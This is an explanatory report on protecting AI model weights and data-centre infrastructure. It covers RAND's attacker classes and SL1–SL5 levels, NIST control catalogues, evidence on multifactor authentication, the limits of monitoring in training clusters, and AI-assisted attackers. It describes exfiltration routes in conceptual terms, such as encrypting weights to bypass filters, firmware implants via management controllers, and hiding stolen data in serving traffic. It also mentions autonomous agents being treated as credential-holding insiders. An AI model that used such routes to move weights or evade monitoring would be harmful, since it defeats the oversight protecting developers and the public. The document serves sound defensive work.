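# Securing AI training and deployment infrastructure: suppliers, access, data centres and monitoring

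## What AI developers and their hosts have to protect, and from whom

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models on clusters of specialised chips. Some clusters are in data centres that the developer owns. Others belong to a compute provider, a company (often a cloud company) that owns the buildings and machines and rents them out. Securing this infrastructure means preventing intruders and untrustworthy insiders at either company from copying the models, using them without permission, or taking over or damaging the machines. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security, but the problem has some peculiarities, many of them because so much of an AI company's spending goes into producing a single set of files.

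### Model weights and where the copies lie

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the design of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers that training sets. The weights start out random. During training, software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the weights encode what the model can do.

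Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Filters, usage rules and account bans are applied by software around the model, which a thief has no reason to install, and further training can remove the refusals trained into the weights. The US research organisation RAND (2024) compared the costs of training and running a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These figures are for older models, but the gap between the two costs explains why weights attract thieves. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

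Engineers commonly store each weight in one or two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes. Developers of the leading models mostly keep the number of weights secret, but outside estimates put GPT-4 in the terabytes. This size makes the weights harder to steal than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that consulted 21 security experts, points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that moving one covertly out of a building is hard.

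The number of copies makes a model's weights harder to defend. During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and the software regularly saves a snapshot, or checkpoint, to storage so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Researchers then load copies to test the model and to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). Once the model goes on sale, every group of servers that answers customers holds a full copy in memory, often in several regions. Encryption protects a file in storage, but ordinary chips can only calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the weights are exposed in memory while the model runs.

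RAND sorted these places into five environments: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, in which another organisation runs the model on its own machines. A model is only as secure as its worst-guarded copy. A developer may secure the training cluster and still have the model stolen through a checkpoint that somebody copied to a test server and forgot.

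### Who can reach the model on its way to a customer

Following a single model along its path is useful because more people have some access to it than the phrase "the developer's model" suggests.

An attack on a model can begin before the model exists, because chip designers, factories, server assemblers and the writers of firmware (the low-level software built into a device) all shape the machines that will later hold its weights. IAPS warned that attackers could tamper with servers, and even with cables, cooling or power systems, before installation. Freight brokers, warehouse staff and drivers also handle the equipment. *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, a Tom's Hardware article summarising an NBC investigation, put the value of computing gear stolen on the road since June 2026 at over $100 million. Those thieves wanted to resell the hardware, but a criminal who can collect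 a truckload by impersonating a haulier could, in principle, also add something to the cargo before sending it on.

In the data centre, the provider's technicians install the servers, replace failed parts and update firmware. Its administrators have privileged access, which lets a person or program change systems, read protected data or grant rights to others. Someone who controls the lowest layer of a server's software can read what the programs above it keep in memory, including model weights, unless special hardware prevents it.

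The developer's own people come next. Infrastructure engineers keep the training run going and can usually access the checkpoints. Researchers want to inspect and modify the weights as part of their job. Contractors and outside testers may receive accounts on internal systems, and RAND listed third-party auditors alongside employees as holders of privileged access whose credentials an attacker could abuse. RAND was particularly concerned about "break glass" accounts, which, according to experts it spoke to, several companies keep for emergencies or legal demands. Such an account can access every relevant encryption key, and its holder may work in a legal department and have little technical training.

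Customers normally have no access to the weights. They send text to an interface and receive text back. Two common arrangements widen that access. Some cloud companies resell a developer's model from their own platform, so their serving staff gain access too. In an on-premises deployment, the weights sit in the customer's building, and the developer depends on whatever locks, contracts and hardware it arranged beforehand.

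### How a cloud contract divides the work

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under what they call "shared responsibility". In the basic arrangement, the provider is responsible for the buildings, guards, power, network equipment and physical servers, and for the virtualisation layer, the software that splits one machine among several tenants. The customer, here the AI developer, is responsible for user accounts and permissions, operating systems, its own programs, encryption settings and deciding which data go where. The division depends on the product. A developer that rents bare machines is responsible for more of the software, while one that buys a managed service, in which the provider also runs the operating system and the database, is responsible for less. A company that owns its data centres is responsible for everything.

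Many failures are the customer's responsibility. RAND cited a Google Cloud finding that weak passwords accounted for nearly half of security incidents on its customers' accounts. Fencing around a data centre would not have prevented these incidents. Identity systems can span both the customer's side and the provider's. In the SolarWinds breach, which spread through a compromised software supplier, the attackers forged authentication tokens for Microsoft's cloud and used them to access the victims' resources there. Cloud hosting is still a good choice for a small firm, and RAND observed that organisations gain a range of protections simply by using modern cloud platforms.

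For a frontier developer (one whose models match or exceed the most capable of their time), the difficult security problems are those where responsibility is split between companies. The developer cannot easily inspect the firmware of a chip that its provider bought from a manufacturer, which bought components from others. The provider may not know which of its thousands of rented servers hold a model valuable enough to attract a state's attention. According to IAPS, weaknesses that several vendors share responsibility for defending are among the most urgent to fix. A private firm will also tend to spend too little on preventing a breach because it does not bear the full cost, part of which falls on competitors and on national security.

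### Four kinds of harm

Theft of model weights is the most discussed harm in the literature. The thief copies the files out of the protected system, which security specialists call exfiltration. The owner still has the model and may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall a copy that has spread. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

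A hosted model can be misused without its weights being stolen. A paying customer, or someone with a customer's stolen password, sends requests that the developer forbids, such as for help writing attack software. The developer can at least see the requests and close the account. Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, has features of both misuse and theft, because the copier uses the ordinary interface but gains some of the model's capabilities. RAND included distillation in its list of ways to steal a model because its report covered mimicry as well as copying.

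Theft of computing time is a less serious crime. An intruder who gains access to a cloud account uses it to mine cryptocurrency or train a model they could not otherwise afford. The victim pays the bill and loses computing capacity. Shutting the intruder out ends the loss, unless the account also gave them access to more sensitive systems.

Sabotage ranges from wrecking a cooling system to corrupting training data so that the finished model misbehaves. IAPS treated it as one of the two main aims a hostile state might have, alongside stealing intellectual property, because armies and industries may come to depend on AI systems. RAND left the poisoning of training data out of its catalogue, reasoning that it is seldom a step in stealing weights.

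A measure that "secures" an AI system against one threat may not protect it against another. Capping how much data can leave a server each day slows the theft of weights but doesn't stop a saboteur, who doesn't need to take anything out. Encrypting stored checkpoints doesn't stop a customer from asking a running model for help with a crime. Most published frameworks, including the most influential one, address only theft.

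### RAND's framework

That framework comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024. By then, several developers had published voluntary policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but without concrete plans for what that security would consist of. RAND wanted to give companies and officials a common language for discussing it. RAND interviewed 32 experts (the conclusion says 31): eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government national-security specialists, six figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats, which come from people who misuse their legitimate access.

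From the interviews and the published literature they compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the target's machines
- compromising passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system altogether, for instance through a less secure copy
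- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions
- physical access, from planted devices to an armed break-in
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired

A method made the list if the authors found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Some of the cases are mundane. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

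RAND then defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of the same number. Both the classes and the levels are cumulative, so an OC4 operation, for example, can do whatever an OC3 operation can. The table gives the rough size of an operation in each class and some of the measures each level adds.

| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget per operation | Matching level, with examples of new measures |
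|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: multifactor authentication, access logs |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million | SL3: copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
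| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4: hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: complete network isolation, eight independent layers |

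The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 makes no allowance for insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach, because no one could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and the missing technology might take about five years to develop and deploy. It also stressed that the levels were not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

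### What the feasibility scores mean

RAND scored every attack vector for every class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5 to decide which defences belong at which level. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. A defence enters the framework at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the method it counters, with adjustments that RAND made in consultation with the experts.

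To illustrate its scores to the press, RAND chose the exploitation of an existing flaw in the machine-learning software stack, the libraries and tools that developers use to train and run models. An amateur has a chance of success of under 20 percent, a score of 1, and a top-priority state operation has one of over 80 percent, a score of 5. A lone professional scores 2, while a crime syndicate and a standard operation by a leading state institution both score 4. The largest jump is between the lone professional and the crime syndicate, so by this method a developer that prepares only for lone hackers leaves out most of the danger, even if no government attacks it.

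Nine of the 38 methods, by contrast, score 1 for all three lower classes and more for at least one of the state classes (eight, according to RAND's text). One of them is getting an agent hired, which scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 across the five classes. A company with ordinary commercial security would probably not have planned for these methods.

These numbers are rounded expert opinion, not measured success rates. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They first gave their own estimates, then responded to tentative scores from the authors, who encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought wrong. Silence about a score could therefore mean agreement or simply lack of time. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and the authors describe the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. The authors also set aside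 any expert's claim that a class of attacker could not carry out an attack if documented cases contradicted it. Overall, the evidence supports the existence of the methods much better than it supports the percentages.

Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection, and assumes the most capable attacker within the class. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several steps remain, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80 percent chance of losing the model. If a theft took three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, it would succeed about one time in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If an attack has chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack with a 20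 percent chance, tried ten times, therefore has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since one good defence may stop them all, but the calculation shows why low scores offer limited reassurance against an attacker who can keep trying. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Their views on SL1 and SL2 largely converged, but their views on the upper two levels ranged from the opinion that SL3 measures would suffice against everybody to the opinion that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement from public records, because successful state operations tend to stay secret. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced attacks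 they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore suspected that its scores were too low.

Even so, people who disagree about what to build now mostly state their disagreement in RAND's terms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints RAND's five attacker classes unchanged and adds a parallel set of levels for protecting the ideas behind a model, as opposed to its weights.

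There are four main views in this debate. Some argue that developers should apply established security controls thoroughly, because these would stop most realistic attackers and most organisations implement them only in part. Others argue that only isolated data centres, designed for security from the start, can withstand the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for that level of protection. A third group expects attackers to compromise some server whatever the developer does, and prefers technical limits that hold even then, such as a cap on outgoing data or hardware that hides the weights from the machine's own operator. Sceptics reply that guarding weights achieves little when rivals can copy a model's abilities through its public interface. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three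 US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale.

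## The case for applying established security controls thoroughly

Established controls matter because the people likely to try to steal a model favour easy methods, such as guessing a password, exploiting outdated software or using an old account that nobody closed. They are criminals who want something to sell or hold to ransom, a few employees and contractors with a grudge or a buyer, and state hackers working through long lists of targets. Engineers have known for years how to block these methods, but companies still suffer breaches because they apply the fixes in most places and miss a few.

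In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for Russian foreign intelligence had broken into the email of senior staff. The hackers tried likely passwords on a small number of accounts until one worked, then used that account to reach the email. The account belonged to an old test system and lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to the password. Microsoft sells multifactor authentication to other organisations but had not applied it to this account. The attackers had a state's resources, but they got in by a method that an amateur could have used.

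According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no one had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The report presumably does not count the leaks that RAND tallied in 2024 as thefts. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence for any view, because ordinary controls may be working, capable thieves may not have tried very hard, or they may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

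Established controls are also worth applying now because protection against the most capable states may still be years away, and developers have models to protect in the meantime. The work also counts towards the higher security levels if stronger protection comes later. But RAND warned in 2024 that avoiding significant gaps is very hard and requires comprehensive implementation of a broad set of practices. A company that does four-fifths of the work may therefore get much less than four-fifths of the protection.

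These controls would plausibly make attacks harder even for states, because a state that can no longer get in through a test account has to spend more, take longer and risk exposing better tools. Supporters sometimes claim that the controls would also stop most state hackers, but RAND does not expect SL3 to stop even the standard operations of leading state institutions. The established catalogues also contain controls designed to counter states. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, revised a set of enhanced requirements for contractors whose sensitive government data may attract state-linked intruders. According to Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, NIST added 80 controls, and much of the new material concerns suppliers. Because some intruders are expected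 to get in, the requirements cover limiting the damage and recovering as well as keeping intruders out.

### RAND's list of controls for SL3

A security team needs something more like a checklist than RAND's 2024 levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, proposes 262 security controls for protecting model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company could put them in place step by step within 6 to 12 months.

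RAND adapted the controls from NIST Special Publication 800-53, the general catalogue that US government agencies and many of their suppliers already use. Each control states something an organisation must do, in terms an auditor can check. For example, AC-2 (account management) requires a company to decide who may have an account, review the accounts and remove those no longer needed. The catalogue has over 1,000 controls, too many for any one system, so NIST also publishes smaller sets, called baselines, for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high damage. The high baseline has 370 controls, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. An overlay is a document that adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls and adding guidance.

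Building on this catalogue is practical because auditors already know it, cloud companies have documented how they meet much of it, and a developer can ask a compute provider for evidence in familiar terms. A completely new standard would take years to become as well established.

The count of 262 controls is a poor measure of the work involved, because one control can contain several. GitLab (2026), a software company that built its own framework after trying to use SP 800-53, found that AC-2 alone amounted to at least six distinct controls, with different owners and tests. GitLab also found that having too many controls can make a system less secure, because staff find ways around rules that are irrelevant or too restrictive. Applying controls thoroughly therefore has to mean applying well-chosen ones to every machine and account they should cover, rather than adding more to lengthen the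 list.

With hundreds of controls to implement, the order matters too. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, worked with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA on a way to set priorities. Its *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology* scores each SP 800-53 control against catalogues of attackers' techniques to identify the most effective controls. RAND uses similar reasoning to match controls to attack vectors. Both methods rely on judgements about what a control should stop rather than measurements of how often it has done so.

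It is unclear how much of this work AI companies have already done. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3 already. If so, the remaining benefit of RAND's proposal is mostly in finding gaps and proving they are closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes more variation, with some developers committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders and others having made no public commitment on security. Before August 2026 nobody could have checked such commitments against RAND's 262 controls, and a company's general claim to be "at SL3" could mean many things.

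### From an attack to the control that blocks it

A control works by removing something that an attack needs. The simplest example is a stray copy of a model's weights. If a researcher downloads a checkpoint to a laptop to test the model at home, malware on the laptop or a thief who steals it can get the file. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), RAND's guide for developers in general, tells developers to store weights on secure servers, never on local devices, and to isolate that storage from outside access. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes a further control, hardware-based encryption of the stored files, which makes a stolen disk useless without the key. These controls don't stop someone who logs in to the server with valid credentials, so the next controls have to deal with logins.

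In the LastPass breach, attackers who had broken into an employee's home computer installed a program that recorded keystrokes and captured the employee's master password. Multifactor authentication did not help, because the employee had already passed it before typing the password. Either of two other controls in SP 800-53 would have interrupted the attack if the company had applied it to that computer. Flaw remediation (SI-2) requires an organisation to install security updates within a set time, including the one this computer lacked. The control on external systems (AC-20) restricts work on machines that the company doesn't manage, such as home computers.

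An intruder who has reached a checkpoint can encrypt the model weights before sending them out, which hides them from a filter at the network's edge that might otherwise recognise them. SP 800-53 addresses this in AC-4(4), an enhancement to its control on information flow, which requires an organisation to prevent encrypted data from bypassing the filter. The organisation can decrypt the traffic for inspection, block it, or cut off connections that it cannot inspect. NIST includes this enhancement only in the high baseline. The moderate baseline is reasonable for most businesses, but a developer that adopted it would have a filter that an intruder could bypass with free encryption software.

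Insiders don't need to break in because they already have access. An engineer who has quietly accepted a rival's offer, for example, keeps that access until somebody removes it. Under AC-2(13), a company must disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk within a set time of discovering the risk. This control depends on a manager noticing the risk and telling the security team, so it doesn't stop an insider whom no one suspects. Rules that limit what even a trusted administrator can do alone are a separate defence and have their own problems.

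### What NIST finds missing in AI data centres

SP 800-53 was written with ordinary information systems in mind, and an AI cluster differs from these in ways that affect whether the controls work. NIST approached this question through high-performance computing (HPC) systems, or supercomputers, which also link thousands of processors by fast networks and which scientists have shared for decades. SP 800-223, published in 2024, analyses the threats to these systems and divides a supercomputer into four zones: one for computing, one for storage, one for user access and one for administration.

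The second step was an overlay, SP 800-234, which NIST issued in final form in May 2026. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) started from the moderate baseline and tailored 60 controls with guidance for HPC. They took speed into account, because supercomputer users will resist any protection that slows their calculations much. Several of them run supercomputers at US national laboratories and universities.

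NIST then examined how far this work applies to AI. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, published in July 2026 as draft SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) keep the four zones and look for differences in each. Their most basic finding is that there are no established standards, guidelines or best practices specific to AI data centres yet. The differences they describe explain why AI data centres cannot simply use the HPC overlay instead.

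The entry zone of an AI data centre that serves a commercial model is exposed to more attackers than that of a supercomputer. A supercomputer admits a limited number of scientists, while the data centre takes requests from the public through an AI gateway, which routes each request to a server and filters what goes in and out. Prompts are long and free-form, so the usual checks on what users can request don't suit them well. Large datasets entering and results leaving through the same zone add to the exposure. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to log requests together with the model's responses to detect suspicious patterns.

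In the computing zone, several customers may share one accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. If the system doesn't clear the chip's memory after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Researchers have also flipped bits in a graphics chip's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, which was enough to ruin a model's accuracy. Guo and Tomlinson add that the chips, their firmware and their drivers often lack sufficient monitoring.

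An intruder can bypass the usual controls by attacking a server's firmware. Every server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works even when the main operating system doesn't, and it can change the server's startup settings. An intruder who takes over the controller can plant code in the startup firmware. That code runs before the operating system and remains even if the security team reinstalls all the software or replaces the hard drive. The proposed defence is a hardware root of trust, a component that an attacker cannot alter and that verifies each piece of software before it runs.

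Audits also need to change, because auditors traditionally examine a system at one moment, while developers update models often and spread their data across many stores. Guo and Tomlinson call for continuous, automated records of who touched which data, without slowing the computation. They also recommend "zero trust", in which the system checks every user, device and program afresh instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. A person should give final approval before a model goes into production.

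These recommendations are general principles, which Guo and Tomlinson intend as groundwork for later guidelines. A security team could not audit itself against them as it could against RAND's 262 controls. They cover only the computing environment, and NIST plans to deal with buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff elsewhere. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley published on Mondaq, points out that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility of operators, customers and model owners but emphasises operators more. The comment period ended on 25 September 2026, and no final version had appeared by early October.

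*ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a specification by ETSI, a European standards body, that prohibits remote access to root accounts, the most powerful accounts on a machine. The specification also calls for isolation between users who share an accelerator, separate encryption keys for each customer, and decryption tied to particular hardware. Most of these are familiar controls applied to new components, which is roughly what supporters of applying established controls would predict.

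### Measurements from ordinary companies

Good data on whether security controls work are scarce. Companies choose their own controls, breaches often stay secret, and a firm that was never attacked looks the same as one that repelled an attack. A few studies provide better evidence than expert opinion, and their results vary widely between controls.

Multifactor authentication has the strongest result. *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer and colleagues, 2023) studied business accounts on Microsoft's cloud identity service that had shown suspicious activity. It combined manual account reviews with a statistical method that epidemiologists use to estimate hidden populations. Multifactor authentication reduced the risk of a takeover by 99.22 percent overall and by 98.56 percent for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Dedicated authentication apps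 worked better than text messages. The study was observational, so accounts with the extra protection may also have had more careful owners, and the researchers worked for a company that sells the product. Even so, a selection effect would have to be very large to explain most of a hundredfold difference.

Training employees to recognise phishing, by contrast, made little difference in a large experiment. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. They randomly assigned staff to different kinds of training or to none, and showed the training when someone fell for a fake message. Trained employees fell for the simulated messages only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and most people spent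 a minute or less on the training page. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference. The wording of the message mattered far more. Under 2 percent clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

Together the two studies favour controls that still work after a person makes a mistake. By the end of the hospital experiment, more than half the staff had clicked on at least one phishing link. An attacker who needs only one click from a staff of thousands will get it, so security depends on what that click gives the attacker. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring physical security keys in early 2017. These keys respond only to the genuine website, so they protect even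 an employee who believes a fake login page is real.

Insurers can compare whole companies because they know which ones filed claims. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that "hardened" their systems, by switching off unneeded functions and applying secure settings, were more than five times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Companies that patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have an incident, while those that used multifactor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely. The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, access and malware, and the government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims.

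These are correlations. A company that patches within a week probably does many other things well, and clients filling in an insurer's questionnaire have a reason to overstate their security. The 92 percent surely includes some firms that sought certification because they were already careful.

Microsoft's 99 percent and Marsh McLennan's 1.4 times are compatible because they measure different things. Microsoft counted accounts, while an insurer counts companies, which can suffer a breach through any one account. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has 1,000 accounts and that an intruder has a 1 percent chance each year of taking over an unprotected account and a 0.01 percent chance of taking over a protected one.

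| Accounts with multifactor authentication | Chance that at least one account falls in a year |
|---|---|
| None of 1,000 | Over 99.9 percent |
| 950 of 1,000 | About 45 percent |
| All 1,000 | About 10 percent |

Protecting the last 50 accounts removes 35 percentage points of risk. The calculation assumes accounts are independent, which real ones are not, but it shows how an excellent control can look mediocre in companies that apply it almost everywhere. Marsh McLennan likewise found that multifactor authentication helped only where a company used it for all remote logins, all administrators and all sensitive data. This is the best quantitative argument for applying controls thoroughly, and the old Microsoft test account is a real example of incomplete coverage.

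### Which results carry over to AI clusters

The result on multifactor authentication should apply well to the people who work at an AI developer. They log in with the same kinds of accounts as other office workers, so a thief with an engineer's password faces the same second check. The result applies less well to the cluster, where most logins involve no person. Programs fetch checkpoints, start jobs and copy data using stored keys and tokens, and a program cannot tap a security key. Guo and Tomlinson class autonomous AI agents as potential insiders because they also hold and use credentials. The study also provides little evidence about targeted attacks. Criminals who try leaked passwords on millions of accounts move on when they can't get into one, but someone who wants a particular model has a reason to look for another way in.

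Patching is harder to transfer to AI training. An ordinary company can restart its servers at night, but a training run may occupy thousands of machines for weeks, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed node can halt it. Interruptions are expensive, so operators have a reason to postpone updates. But hardware at this scale fails daily, sometimes hourly, so operators already need software that moves work off a broken machine while the rest continue. The same software should let them update a few healthy machines at a time. Updates that all the machines must receive at once, such as a change to the network that connects them, would still require a pause.

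Hardening is probably the established control that transfers best to AI clusters. A cluster consists of thousands of nearly identical machines that run a narrow set of programs, so an engineer can write one strict configuration and apply it everywhere. This is harder in an office, where hundreds of people want different software. However, the uniformity of a cluster also means that a flaw an intruder finds in one machine is present in all of them.

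RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals, but these studies of ordinary companies provide little evidence about insiders. An engineer with valid access passes the second check, uses a fully patched machine and doesn't need a phishing email to get in.

### Whether monitoring tools can keep up

Many established controls rely on someone being able to watch the traffic. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, questions whether this is possible in data centres that train frontier models. It compares the most widely used standards, including SP 800-53, with the way such a data centre works, and concludes that the standards were not designed for it.

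Standard practice is to divide a network into segments and inspect the traffic between them, especially traffic that enters or leaves the building. The main problem is that nearly all traffic in a training cluster runs between the machines inside, as thousands of chips exchange partial results after every step. A link of 400 gigabits per second, a common speed in these clusters, could carry a one-terabyte model in 20 seconds, and 10,000 such links could carry 500 terabytes a second. No ordinary inspection tool can read that much. The chips also commonly write directly into each other's memory, bypassing the operating system, where security software usually runs. The foundation concludes that some of the enforcement points that standards assume don't exist in these networks, and that monitoring methods that work in an office may be infeasible at such speeds.

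Responding to an alarm is also harder. In an office, a security team that sees something odd disconnects the machine and investigates. In a training cluster, disconnecting machines can waste expensive computing time, so a manager will be tempted to wait for more proof. The foundation recommends writing plans in advance for incidents such as weight theft and tampering with checkpoints. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its general guidance on incidents to AI and to study how logging should change.

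There is a good case for established controls, at least against theft, because a thief has to get the weights out of the data centre, and far less data crosses that boundary than circulates inside. Guo and Tomlinson describe data transfer nodes, the machines through which large files enter and leave, and consider monitoring and logging there essential. An operator can also monitor the management network, which carries administrators' commands and has comparatively little traffic. The foundation itself recommends treating this network and the checkpoint stores as among the most sensitive systems in the building. Alarms at these points may miss a slow and careful thief if the theft looks too much like normal traffic.

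The reply is weaker for sabotage, which can happen entirely within the traffic that nobody can inspect, and for data centres that serve customers. The foundation analysed only training sites with one owner and one tenant, where the weights have few legitimate reasons to leave. A site that answers millions of requests constantly sends out data, and an attacker could hide stolen weights in it.

Despite its criticism, the foundation wants to keep the established catalogue. It proposes an overlay that starts from the high baseline of SP 800-53 and records where AI networks need a substitute for a control that cannot work there. NIST's overlay for supercomputers starts from the moderate baseline, which lacks measures such as the check on encrypted traffic. The high baseline seems the better starting point given who might want a frontier model. An accurate list of the controls that don't work in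 a cluster would also be more useful than a certificate based on the false assumption that they all work.

### Attackers who have AI as well

If AI does part of an attacker's work, attackers in each of RAND's 2024 classes can do more with the same budget. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, expects AI models to give increasing power to adversaries with fewer resources. A company that meets RAND's SL3 list could then face criminals who operate as a state institution did when RAND drew up the classes.

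The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has produced some of the best evidence on this. It builds simulated company networks and asks a model to attack them without human help. The model must get from an initial foothold to a final target through many linked steps. In the institute's 2026 results, newer models got much further through these steps than earlier ones. However, the simulated networks have no active defenders, and models aren't penalised for attacks that would be easy to detect. The tests therefore show that AI can increasingly break into poorly defended networks at low cost, but they provide much less evidence about networks with SL3 protection.

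Guo and Tomlinson point to a second trend, the shrinking time between the announcement of a software flaw and its first use in an attack. They put the average decrease since 2018 at "more than 1,000" but give no unit, so the size of the decrease is unclear. Defenders have not kept pace. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 percent of a set of exploited flaws in firewalls and similar equipment during the year, and that the median fix took 32 days. Even the seven-day deadline that did well in Marsh McLennan's data would be too slow against an attacker who can exploit a flaw within hours.

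When attacks cost less, attackers can also make more of them. A criminal group that can afford three independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, has about a 14 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to a tenth, the group can afford 30, and its chance rises to about 79 percent, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before.

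The developer can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own systems first, though no one has measured which side gains more in a well-run data centre. It is more reliable to assess the controls one by one, because AI affects them unevenly. A security key rejects a fake login page however persuasive the email that led there, and a weight file that was never on a laptop cannot leak from it, so these controls stay effective even when AI lets attackers make many more attempts. AI does much more to weaken controls that rely on people spotting a deception or on patching a flaw before attackers exploit it. Anyone implementing RAND's list would be wise to revise its patching and response deadlines every few months, and to prioritise controls that do not depend on the attacker being slow.

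## The case for isolated, purpose-built data centres

Supporters of isolated data centres mostly agree that established controls would stop ordinary criminals. They worry about the few states that could make stealing one model a top priority, the class of attacker that RAND calls OC5. They argue that no developer can defend an internet-connected facility against such an attacker, however well it patches and configures its machines. In their view, the developer has to disconnect the facility and plan for this years before it needs the protection.

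According to Nevo, the codebases of leading AI companies can run to billions of lines, far more than anyone can check for every flaw. An attacker may need only one zero-day, a flaw the defenders don't know about. RAND's 2024 list of attack methods includes access to zero-days "at scale", and patching within a week, or even an hour, doesn't fix a flaw nobody has reported. Every connected service gives the attacker another place to try one. Thiergart (2025), speaking as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force in the talk *Security*, therefore argued for radically simpler systems. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a slide deck on designing an AI data centre to withstand attacks by a state, similarly concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose facility "has limited upside". These are engineers' judgements from design work rather than test results.

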